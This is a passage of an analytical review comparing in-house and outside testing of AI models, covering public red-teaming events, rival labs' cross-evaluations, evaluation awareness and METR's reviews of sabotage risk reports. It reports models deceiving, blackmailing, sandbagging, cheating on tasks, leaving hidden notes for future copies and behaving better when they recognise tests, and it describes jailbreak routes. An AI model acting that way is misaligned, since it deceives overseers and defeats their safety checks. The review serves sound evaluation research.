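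Others described practical obstacles. An employee of a company that evaluates models said that most of the topics had no good tests and that designing them took a long time. An interviewee at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of research staff.

These accounts include both tests that nobody ran and subjects that companies preferred not to discuss. A better test or a larger team could help with the missing tests, but it would not make a company publish something embarrassing. Incentives seem to matter a great deal in environmental reporting. Developers produced environmental figures in 2022, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for why they later stopped.

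Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and all ten were in Europe or North America.

### Public red-teaming in the United States

Public red-teaming brings in people from outside the industry to make a model misbehave, usually at an organised event. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that public red-teaming can correct several weaknesses of in-house red teams, which may lack diversity and tend to use the developer's categories of harm. Their main American example is an exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in autumn 2024 in connection with NIST, the US standards agency.

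Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven AI applications for the NIST pilot. The exercise began online and was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant invent facts and a television guide reveal spoilers.

The scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious problems. According to the pilot's instructions (NIST, 2025), a television spoiler stood in for private or dangerous information, and a recipe that ignored an allergy stood in for risks such as harmful bias. These substitutes made it safe to invite the public, but an application that reveals spoilers might still protect medical records well.

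NIST also tested the applications with short lists of set questions, so the two methods can be roughly compared. It published example scores for three pairings of an application with a scenario, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The scores for breaches of the application's rules on what it may reveal or withhold were higher with red-teamers than with set questions in two pairings (3.9 against 3.0, and 5.4 against 5.0) and lower in the third (4.2 against 5.3).

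Lists of three to eight questions thus did about as well on this measure as people trying to break the applications. A company's own staff could easily have written such questions. However, the scores summarise whole sets of conversations, so a rare and serious failure that only one red-teamer found would barely change them.

Success was also hard to judge. In 111 of 741 initial judgments (15%) across all the pilot's forms of testing, NIST's annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

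### The in-person stage

The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to a second stage at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October. There they worked in two teams to test products from four companies. One participant recalls in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that they worked together on systems including chatbots and a video avatar generator. The organisers asked the red-teamers to produce harms in six categories from a NIST list of risks, and to assess whether the list was useful for red-teaming.

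About 40 participants found 139 ways around AI systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED. Meta's Llama model, for instance, would explain how to join terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

The participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. This may be as valuable as another list of failures, because a team that can't tell what belongs in a category can't test it properly. But a developer's staff working with the same list might have made the same complaint, and with good reason, since an unclear category makes it hard for a company to know whether it has done enough.

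The full report on the in-person stage did not appear. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report was still unpublished. Kennedy and colleagues later described the exercise's design but did not say how many attacks succeeded. NIST has continued the wider programme and issued a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026.

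Without the full report, outsiders can't check how serious the 139 findings were or how many described the same weakness. The Decoder calls them new but does not say whether the companies' own testers already knew of any. Company representatives at the event could have answered that question.

### An earlier exercise at DEF CON

The best-known public exercise took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, participants submitted 6,384 reports of successful attacks, and the organisers accepted 2,702.

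| | DEF CON, 2023 | NIST-linked, online, 2024 | NIST-linked, in person, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 457 enrolled | Top 30 invited |
| Targets | Models from eight developers | Meal, travel and television assistants | Products from four companies |
| Successful reports | 2,702 accepted | No published total | 139, according to press reports |
| Inside team on the same task | None | None | None |

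The White House article *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) drew an early lesson from DEF CON, that outside red-teaming can be an effective way to identify novel risks, while the organisers were still analysing the results. An accepted report showed that a participant had made a model misbehave, but not that the behaviour was new to the model's developer.

The DEF CON and NIST-linked exercises show that members of the public can break AI systems, sometimes in ways that depend on languages or experience that a company's staff may lack. But neither exercise had an inside team working on the same task, so they can't show that the public finds failures insiders systematically miss. The in-person stage is especially hard to interpret because the organisers chose participants for their high scores. If those participants had outperformed a company's staff, their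 skill would have explained the result as well as their being outsiders.

Organisers could learn much more with little extra effort if each company deposited a sealed list of the failures it already knew about before an event. Afterwards, someone independent could count how many of the participants' findings were on the list. This would separate new findings from known ones, but it would not replace a second internal team as a control.

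### Which gaps the public can fill

Public red-teamers can help with only some of the seven topics that developers report little about. They can get a model to produce hateful text or reveal personal data, but they can't find out by talking to it how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned. To show bias, they would need many matched comparisons, like those Twitter's staff made.

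An exercise designed around bias can collect this kind of evidence. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator ran a red-teaming challenge on multilingual and multicultural bias, covering nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues say it produced useful data for building new tests. Such tests may matter more than the individual failures, because a developer's staff can run them on every new model.

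Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming focuses too much on flaws in models. They want red teams to examine a project from its conception to its retirement, starting with whether it needs AI at all and whom it might harm. Such a team could ask about energy use or working conditions before the company committed to the project. But most outsiders see a model only once it is nearly finished, so a company would have to involve them much earlier or give this job to its own staff. The paper doesn't test its proposal experimentally, so it remains unclear how many harms this approach would prevent.

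### Reporting flaws and the risk of legal action

Outsiders who find a harmful behaviour independently of an organised event may have trouble reporting it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that reporting channels existed, or which one to use. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

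Legal risk can stop outside research before it produces any findings. Longpre and Appel point out that a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, those terms could cover ordinary methods of testing for bias, which often involve sending a model thousands of similar questions. The company's own staff can run the same tests without breaking any terms. Some of the harms that developers publish least about may therefore also be the riskiest for outsiders to measure.

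Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, meaning a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its published rules. Swiss Post gave participants in its intrusion test similar protection. If the rules cover only security research, a safe harbour would not help someone studying bias or bad medical advice.

A company's promise can't remove every legal risk. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, even keeping the evidence may be a crime. Few of the 12 reporting systems explained what to do in that situation. Longpre and colleagues designed a reporting form, FLARE-AI, that asks about this material at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

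### Flaws that several developers share

Similar AI models often have the same flaws, so a method that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat its competitors'. Outside researchers are well placed to notice this because they can try the same attack on every public model. However, they usually have to report a shared flaw to each company separately, and any company they don't contact may not learn of it.

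When five companies have the same flaw, their internal teams may all have missed it, or they may all know about it and lack a good remedy. Telling these cases apart requires seeing what each company knew before the outsider's report arrived. A central body that received such reports could ask every affected company what it had known, and publish the answers once the flaw was fixed.

Longpre and Appel propose such a body mainly to pass reports to everyone who needs them. FLARE-AI already does part of this job. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and can send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. The form also records details such as the affected model and how to reproduce the problem, which would make repeated reports of the same flaw easier to recognise.

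Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. It is not yet known whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also gives no legal protection, so a researcher who is afraid to tell one company about a flaw has little reason to send the report to several.

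## Rival laboratories and outside evaluators test frontier models

In the summer of 2025, the rival AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each allowed the other to attack its models with some safeguards relaxed, permission that many independent researchers lack. The testers at both companies did this work professionally, so a difference in basic skill is unlikely to explain any failures that one side found and the other had missed. They differed mainly in employer, tools and habits.

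### What the two companies found

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which lets software send queries to a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each company also tested its own models for comparison. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

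Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to the summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse and were more willing to cooperate with misuse in simulated scenarios. Techzine mentions detailed instructions for making drugs as an example. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 also tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in long conversations.

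OpenAI tested how the Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (attempts to get around their safeguards), factual questions and situations that might lead them to deceive. The models did very well on conflicting instructions. They declined to answer up to 70% of the factual questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini usually answered and were wrong more often.

| Result | Tester | What the owner already knew |
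|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperate with misuse | Anthropic | OpenAI had reported that both were easier to jailbreak |
| o4-mini cooperates with misuse | Anthropic | Unclear |
| GPT-4.1 agrees with apparently delusional users | Anthropic | Sycophancy was already a priority after the GPT-4o episode |
| Claude Opus 4 does the same | Anthropic itself | In May, Anthropic had reported "no serious sycophancy" |
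| Claude models decline many factual questions | OpenAI | Anthropic's alignment assessment in May had measured something else |
| Claude models answer harmful requests phrased as history | OpenAI | Anthropic had reported jailbreaks by other methods |
| Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini sometimes deceive | OpenAI | Apollo Research had reported this for both before release |

The o4-mini result comes closest to a failure that only outsiders caught. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published that April, describes how OpenAI trained such models to reason about its safety policies when they receive a dangerous request. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests that summer, o4-mini was generally robust, but it did worse in Anthropic's scenarios. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched its existing efforts to reduce harmful content, but it could have been making those efforts without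 knowing how o4-mini in particular behaved.

The sycophancy result for Claude Opus 4 differs because Anthropic found it in its own model. Anthropic saw very little of concern in the tests with manic and delusional personas described in the model's May 2025 system card, although the model sometimes gave in to insistent users in a separate set of conversations. OpenAI's tests did not cover sycophancy. The exchange may have prompted Anthropic to look again, much as users' complaints prompted Twitter to.

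### When is a refusal a failure?

OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have trained their models with different ideas of what makes a good answer. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. Out of 100 questions, one declines 70 and gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The other declines 10 and gives 45 of each, so it gives three times as many right answers but also makes three times as many errors. OpenAI found something close to this on one set of short factual questions, where o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

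OpenAI said that refusals limited the Claude models' usefulness, and Anthropic could just as easily have called o3's answers reckless. Neither company had missed a bug. The test also barred the models from searching the web. They score extremely well on such questions when they can search, so ordinary users would see less of either problem.

An outside evaluator can also misread a model whose answers are phrased in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI used an automatic grader to mark the jailbreak tests, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the transcripts, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one test, a prejudiced landlord asked what to tell unwanted tenants. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and advised applying them equally to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common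 for Claude.

The scoring rule magnified these errors because it used only the worst tenth of the results. With 60 questions and about 20 disguises for each, that was roughly 120 answers out of 1,200. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of all answers as badly harmful, those 24 answers would make up a fifth of the ones that counted.

One weakness remained after the manual check. The Claude models refused to say how to promote racism but would explain which tactics had worked in the past. o3 resisted this trick better.

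### Tests with a family history

Both companies' tests reflected problems they had already had with their own models. In its May assessment, Anthropic had found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 would help users buy fentanyl and stolen identities when a developer's instructions called for it, so it had an obvious reason to check another company's models for cooperation with misuse. It had also found the model emailing regulators and journalists about apparent fraud, and drifting into talk of spirituality and gratitude in long conversations.

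OpenAI singled out whistleblowing and spirituality as subjects outside the areas it prioritised, and welcomed the extra coverage. Anthropic's spirituality test mainly revealed a problem with Claude, since OpenAI's models made fewer mystical pronouncements than Anthropic's own. A rival's experience broadens a test plan, but some of the tests it adds will be for problems peculiar to the rival's models.

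The same history makes the scores hard to compare. Human red-teamers had found many of OpenAI's instruction-conflict prompts by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave Claude the same prompts word for word. Claude's strong result was partly to be expected, since nobody had searched for prompts that would make it fail. Anthropic acknowledged that its test software might put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Its tests also relied on prefill, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer.

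OpenAI's tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developer or user did not intend, had the same bias. OpenAI built 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and developed most of them by looking for ways to make its own smaller reasoning models misbehave. It ran each scenario 100 times per model. One scenario gives the model an impossible programming task and tests whether it falsely claims success.

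OpenAI's models and Claude performed almost the same, although OpenAI's should have done worse if scenarios chosen this way exposed weaknesses peculiar to them. Claude might have done worse than OpenAI's models on a neutral set of scenarios, or the same situations may cause misbehavior in every developer's models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* gives some support to the second explanation. It describes related tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, o3 and o4-mini withheld or distorted information.

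Repeating the exchange with newer models would help, but Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain rare, and there seems to have been no second one by December 2026. Companies still test competitors' models without an exchange. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and two other organisations, described frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

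### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Three months before the exchange became public, Anthropic published a harsh outside evaluation of an early version of Claude Opus 4. It had hired Apollo Research to test the model for sabotage and deception, to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment.

Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally.

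Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen. The system card contains no dated internal record to confirm this, and "largely" leaves open which findings were new. The claim is still plausible because the card describes a closely related problem in detail. Early versions of the model obeyed almost any harmful instruction from an application's developer, and most of Apollo's tests began with an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost".

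Anthropic staff also traced part of the cause to a fine-tuning dataset they had accidentally left out of training, the only one that contained harmful instructions of this kind. Apollo could hardly have discovered this from outside. Anthropic restored the data and made several other changes, since it did not think the omission was the whole cause.

Anthropic and Apollo reported different results because they tested for different things. Anthropic looked for a hidden goal of the model's own that persisted across situations, and it reported no significant signs of systematic deception in any version it tested, including early ones. Apollo tested whether the model would deceive people once someone had given it a goal and a strong reason to cheat, and it reported record levels of strategic deception. A model can deceive people under Apollo's conditions without having a hidden goal of its own.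 Apollo could also compare the model with other companies' models that it had tested before release, which a single developer's staff may not be able to do.

Nobody ran Apollo's tests again on the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic ran similar scenarios of its own and judged that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. But staff had trained the model on a few prompts derived from those audits, so the final check was not entirely independent of the fix. Anthropic thought the effect was small and added new scenarios as a precaution. An outside rerun would have provided better evidence for little extra work, because the tests already existed.

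OpenAI's scheming tests that summer, also partly Apollo's work, came close to providing one. Claude Opus 4 schemed more when it could reason before acting, but it did not stand out from other companies' models. That supports Anthropic's judgment about the released version.

Anthropic published embarrassing results here despite its incentives to withhold them. Besides Apollo's advice, its system card reports that the released model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one fictional scenario. Anthropic's own evaluators produced that figure, and the company was under no obvious pressure to include it.

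### When a model recognises the test

Apollo's scenarios had toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", and a capable model may recognise from them that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which frontier models could often tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly, which is known as sandbagging.

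Let a be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises, w its rate of misbehaviour when it knows it is being tested, and u its rate when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = a × w + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it doesn't realise it is being tested and 2% when it does. A team whose tests it recognises 80% of the time will measure a rate of 3.6%. A team whose tests it recognises 20% of the time will measure 8.4%, much closer to the 10% that users would encounter. The teams could be equally skilled and still reach different conclusions about whether the model is safe.

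Some experimental evidence supports the idea that w is lower than u. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's head (Hobbhahn, 2025), describes experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it rarer. Some models also searched for the files that would be used to grade them.

The problem has grown quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic found possible signs of evaluation awareness in only 5 of 414 test conversations with Claude Opus 4. By February 2026, Apollo Research was unwilling to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the list of pre-release tests in its *Scheming research*. Longterm Wiki reports that the model's evaluation awareness was too strong for Apollo to assess it properly.

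Good results have also become harder to interpret. UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about its results, partly because of evaluation awareness.

### Muse Spark on public and private tests

Insiders might have an advantage here if they can write tests that no model has seen. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, has the most detailed figures. An AI classifier read the reasoning of Muse Spark, Meta's new model, and flagged any hint that it suspected a test. According to the report's summary, the classifier flagged 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on Meta's internal ones. A later section, which breaks the results down by test, gives 17.6% and 1.0%.

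| Test | Status | Subject | Samples with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Public | Lying | 35.8% |
| DeceptionBench, longer conversations | Public | Lying | 35.6% |
| ImpossibleBench | Public | Cheating on coding tasks | 12.0% |
| AbstentionBench | Public | Admitting that a question can't be answered | 8.5% |
| CharXiv, missing images | Public | Describing pictures that aren't there | 7.0% |
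| IHEval | Public | Conflicting instructions | 6.8% |
| Underspecified Intent | Internal | Ambiguous requests | 2.2% |
| Underlying User Intent | Internal | What a user really wants | 0.4% |
| Sycophancy | Internal | Excessive agreement | 0.2% |

These averages give every test equal weight, although IHEval has 9,131 samples and ImpossibleBench has 100. If every sample counts equally, the rates are about 9.9% and 1.2%. The gap is then roughly eightfold instead of seventeenfold, which is still large.

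Subject matter explains some of the difference between the public and internal rates. A request to lie looks like a test even if it has never been published, and none of Meta's three internal tests is about lying or cheating. Without the two DeceptionBench rows, the public rates range from 7% to 12%, but the lowest is still three times the highest internal rate. Meta suggests that Muse Spark's training data may have included information about the public tests, or that the internal tests may have looked more realistic.

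Two other results count against secrecy as the main explanation. On chemistry and biology tests, including the widely published WMDP questions, suspicion never rose above 2.1%. Multiple-choice questions about chemistry apparently give a model little reason to think that anyone is judging its character. Apollo's alignment tests, which were also internal, produced the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen in any model. Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning, so a model can evidently recognise a private test easily if the test's author has a familiar style.

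The classifier could also count only suspicions that the model stated. When Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether a task was part of a safety evaluation, the model correctly identified about 43% of the tests. The lack of stated suspicions on the internal tests is therefore weak evidence that the model took them for real use.

Meta then compared samples in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't. Behaviour differed significantly on three tests, all public. On AbstentionBench, Muse Spark correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when suspicious and 57% otherwise. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have raised the overall score by only about two percentage points, because the model was suspicious in so few samples. The questions that aroused suspicion may also have been easier to get right.

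Meta concluded that evaluation awareness had not affected its decision to release Muse Spark. The published figures support that conclusion for the chemistry and biology tests, which mattered most to the decision, unless the model recognised them as tests without saying so. But Meta did its analysis as a follow-up, after Apollo had first shown how strong the model's awareness could be. Meta's chemistry and biology results alone would have given little reason to worry.

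Apollo also found more sandbagging than Meta. When Meta warned Muse Spark that showing too much skill could lead to restrictions, its scores on chemistry and biology questions fell by two to four percentage points. Apollo told the model explicitly how its performance would affect deployment, and reported a 32% rate of underperformance. The figures aren't directly comparable, and the difference in instructions may account for much of the gap.

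If insiders have a lasting advantage, it is probably that they can build more realistic tests from conversations with actual users, which outsiders seldom see. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI's models recognised they were being tested far less often in evaluations based on real use than in its usual pre-release tests. An outside evaluator with the same conversations could presumably write tests that are just as hard to recognise. A developer could check this by having its own staff and an outside team write tests on the same subjects from the same user data, and keeping both sets secret until the model had taken them. If the model recognised both sets equally often, the advantage would come from the data rather than from who employs the tester.

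## One safety report reviewed by an inside and an outside team

Developers use test results like these to argue that a model is safe enough to use, and the argument can be weak even if every test is sound. In 2025, Anthropic asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an outside team, METR, to criticise a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful action by the model itself rather than by someone misusing it. Both teams agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. METR's questions also exposed a misunderstanding inside the company about how it had trained the model.

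### The argument about Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of Opus 4 contributing significantly to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". The company wrote the report as practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires such a report only for models that pass a certain threshold, and Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not. No decision depended on the reviewers' verdict, which probably made it easier for everyone to be frank.

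The argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then applied these claims to nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as spoiling safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or distorting government decisions. Anthropic was least able to rule out that the model would try to harm the company by leaking its secrets, but it also considered this the furthest from a catastrophe.

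### Two reviews of the same draft

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave it a draft of the report. Soon afterwards, Anthropic also gave it a draft of the internal team's review.

| | Alignment Stress-Testing Team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Anthropic | Independent non-profit |
| Evidence | The same information as the report's authors | Unredacted report, internal documents, and answers from staff |
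| Verdict on the risk | Agreed with Anthropic | Agreed with Anthropic |
| Doubts | Some framings, arguments and evidence | Three significant and nine minor issues in the final version |

The internal team checked the report's facts and reanalysed many of its results, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by the report's lead author. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both teams doubted parts of the argument and evidence and suggested improvements for future reports.

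Because METR had read the insiders' draft, we can't treat the two reviews as independent. If both teams raised an objection, METR may have taken it from the draft. If only the internal team raised one, METR may have seen no need to repeat it. We therefore can't use the overlap between their lists in the capture-recapture formula, and we can't tell whether the result would be too high or too low. Anthropic could have easily avoided the problem by having each team submit a first list of objections before it saw the other's.

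Both teams also started from Anthropic's own argument. METR accepted that low risk on each of the nine pathways implied low risk of sabotage overall. If Anthropic had left out an important pathway, two reviews organised around its list might both have missed it.

### What METR objected to

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each objection by its effect on the conclusion. An issue is minor if it is very unlikely to change the conclusion, significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the conclusion, and critical if it would probably affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the final report.

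| Objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 might hide bad goals without ever writing about them | Significant |
| Evaluation awareness might have distorted the alignment tests more than Anthropic claimed | Significant |
| The report did not explain how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage | Significant |
| Being easy to trick says little about a model's ability to do complex work | Minor |
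| With very expensive supporting software, Opus 4 might reliably do hour-long programming tasks | Minor |
| A misaligned model might benefit from appearing less capable than it is | Minor |
| Catching obvious flaws planted in test models says little about catching subtle ones | Minor |
| The model might have learned to cheat in training and conceal it | Minor |

The other four minor issues mostly concerned vague or incomplete explanations.

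METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could hardly have fooled its tests, because it would have needed to plan the deception without writing anything down. METR replied that simple deception might need no written plan, because the model could have learned in training to recognise a test or conceal a motive by habit. METR still thought this was unlikely to have happened to a dangerous degree, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

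An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, compared with nine and three in the final one. The drop from 23 to 12 doesn't show how many mistakes Anthropic corrected. Some of the final 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had gone. An issue can disappear because the developer privately explains something, in which case there may have been nothing to correct. Anthropic also dealt with some points that METR raised in conversation or in other messages, and these may never have appeared in either count.

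### A wrong answer about training

The most useful thing METR did may have been to give Anthropic a list of assumptions that METR's assessment relied on and ask for confirmation. One was that training had not directly penalised Opus 4 for writing about deception or other bad behaviour. Such penalties may teach a model to stop mentioning its bad intentions rather than to stop having them, which could falsely reassure anyone who later reads its reasoning for signs of danger.

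Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic acknowledged that only METR's questions had brought the "internal miscommunications" to light, and that working with METR had sped up changes to its practices. The company had already moved away from this kind of training pressure in its newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

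This is the best evidence in the two reviews for the value of an outsider. The internal team had the same information as the people who wrote the report, yet the misunderstanding remained until METR asked about it. But Anthropic's staff found the training pressure in their own records once they had a reason to look, rather than METR finding it through tests of the model. Of the failures described in the opening section, this is closest to one that somebody inside knew about but did not report to the people who needed to know. An internal reviewer with the same checklist might have succeeded too, and a company can easily adopt the checklist.

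The episode also shows how much METR depended on Anthropic's good faith. The company's first answer was wrong, apparently by accident, and METR learned this because Anthropic checked again and reported the result. A deliberate lie would have been much harder to detect. METR had planned structured interviews with employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models to judge the model's abilities, but couldn't directly verify them.

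Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements. Anthropic chose to publish with those disagreements unresolved, so readers can see where the reviewers remained unconvinced.

In a talk, the lead author described METR as having no financial relationship with Anthropic. Gyges disputes METR's financial independence because it declines cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges also points out that Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, used to run the funder that supported the organisation METR grew out of. These links make it more likely that the report's authors and its outside reviewers shared some assumptions about which dangers matter, though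 they don't show that METR softened its findings.

### March 2026: how much can a clean result prove?

METR next reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how likely the assessment was to reveal a dangerous model if there was one.

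Suppose that p is the chance, before any tests, that a model has dangerous goals, and s is the chance that the tests would reveal them. If the tests find nothing, and never raise false alarms, the remaining chance is

p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

If p, the chance that a model is dangerous before testing, is 5%, a clean result from a test that catches 90% of dangerous models reduces that chance to about 0.5%, while a clean result from a test that catches 20% reduces it only to about 4%. The second result accurately reports what the test found, but it gives almost no reassurance that the model is safe.

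METR suspected that Anthropic's assessment was less sensitive than the company believed. It expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it thought there might be more.

Part of METR's evidence came from outside Anthropic. In tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its set-up and checks differed between the two. Outside researchers had seen Opus 4.6 deceive others in a simulated vending business, although the model sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. In 2 of 250 observations from another outside test, it openly reasoned about faking good behaviour. Anthropic's system card had also reported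 over-eager actions when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. These findings gave METR a concrete reason to doubt the assessment, something it had mostly lacked in 2025, though they did not show that Opus 4.6 had a coherent dangerous goal.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of its answers led METR to drop or downgrade objections. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

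METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests and never use them to improve a model, so that good results would be less likely to reflect practice on those tests. It also recommended monitoring close to 100% of internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of 10%.

### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered a different danger, that AI might cause a catastrophe by automating research and speeding it up. The company concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer show the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

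The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven employees said this was unlikely (below a 50% chance), the lowest available answer. Three others said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic explained to METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no.

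The mistake changed the result from 15 negative answers and one missing answer to 16 negative answers. The difference was small, but METR rated it significant because it made the published summary inaccurate. METR could spot the problem only because Anthropic had sent it details of the follow-up. Internal reviewers had already examined the Risk Report, so either they missed the error or nobody acted on their correction.

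Correcting the count would not have fixed a larger problem. All 15 employees would have given the same answer whether they put the chance of replacing a researcher within three months at 40% or at 0.1%, and a 40% chance is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The small sample also limits what the survey can show. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and all had answered "unlikely" straight away, the survey couldn't have ruled out that one in six eligible staff disagreed. If a share x of eligible staff disagreed, the chance that a sample of 16 would include none of them is (1 − x)^16, which stays above 5% until x reaches about 17%. With 100 respondents, that threshold would be about 3%. METR treated the sample size as a minor issue, which is reasonable, since more respondents would not have helped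 much if the lowest answer still covered everything from 0% to 50%.

Adding respondents wouldn't correct an error they all shared. Sixteen colleagues who use the same model in similar ways are likely to share some misconceptions about it. METR's earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work.

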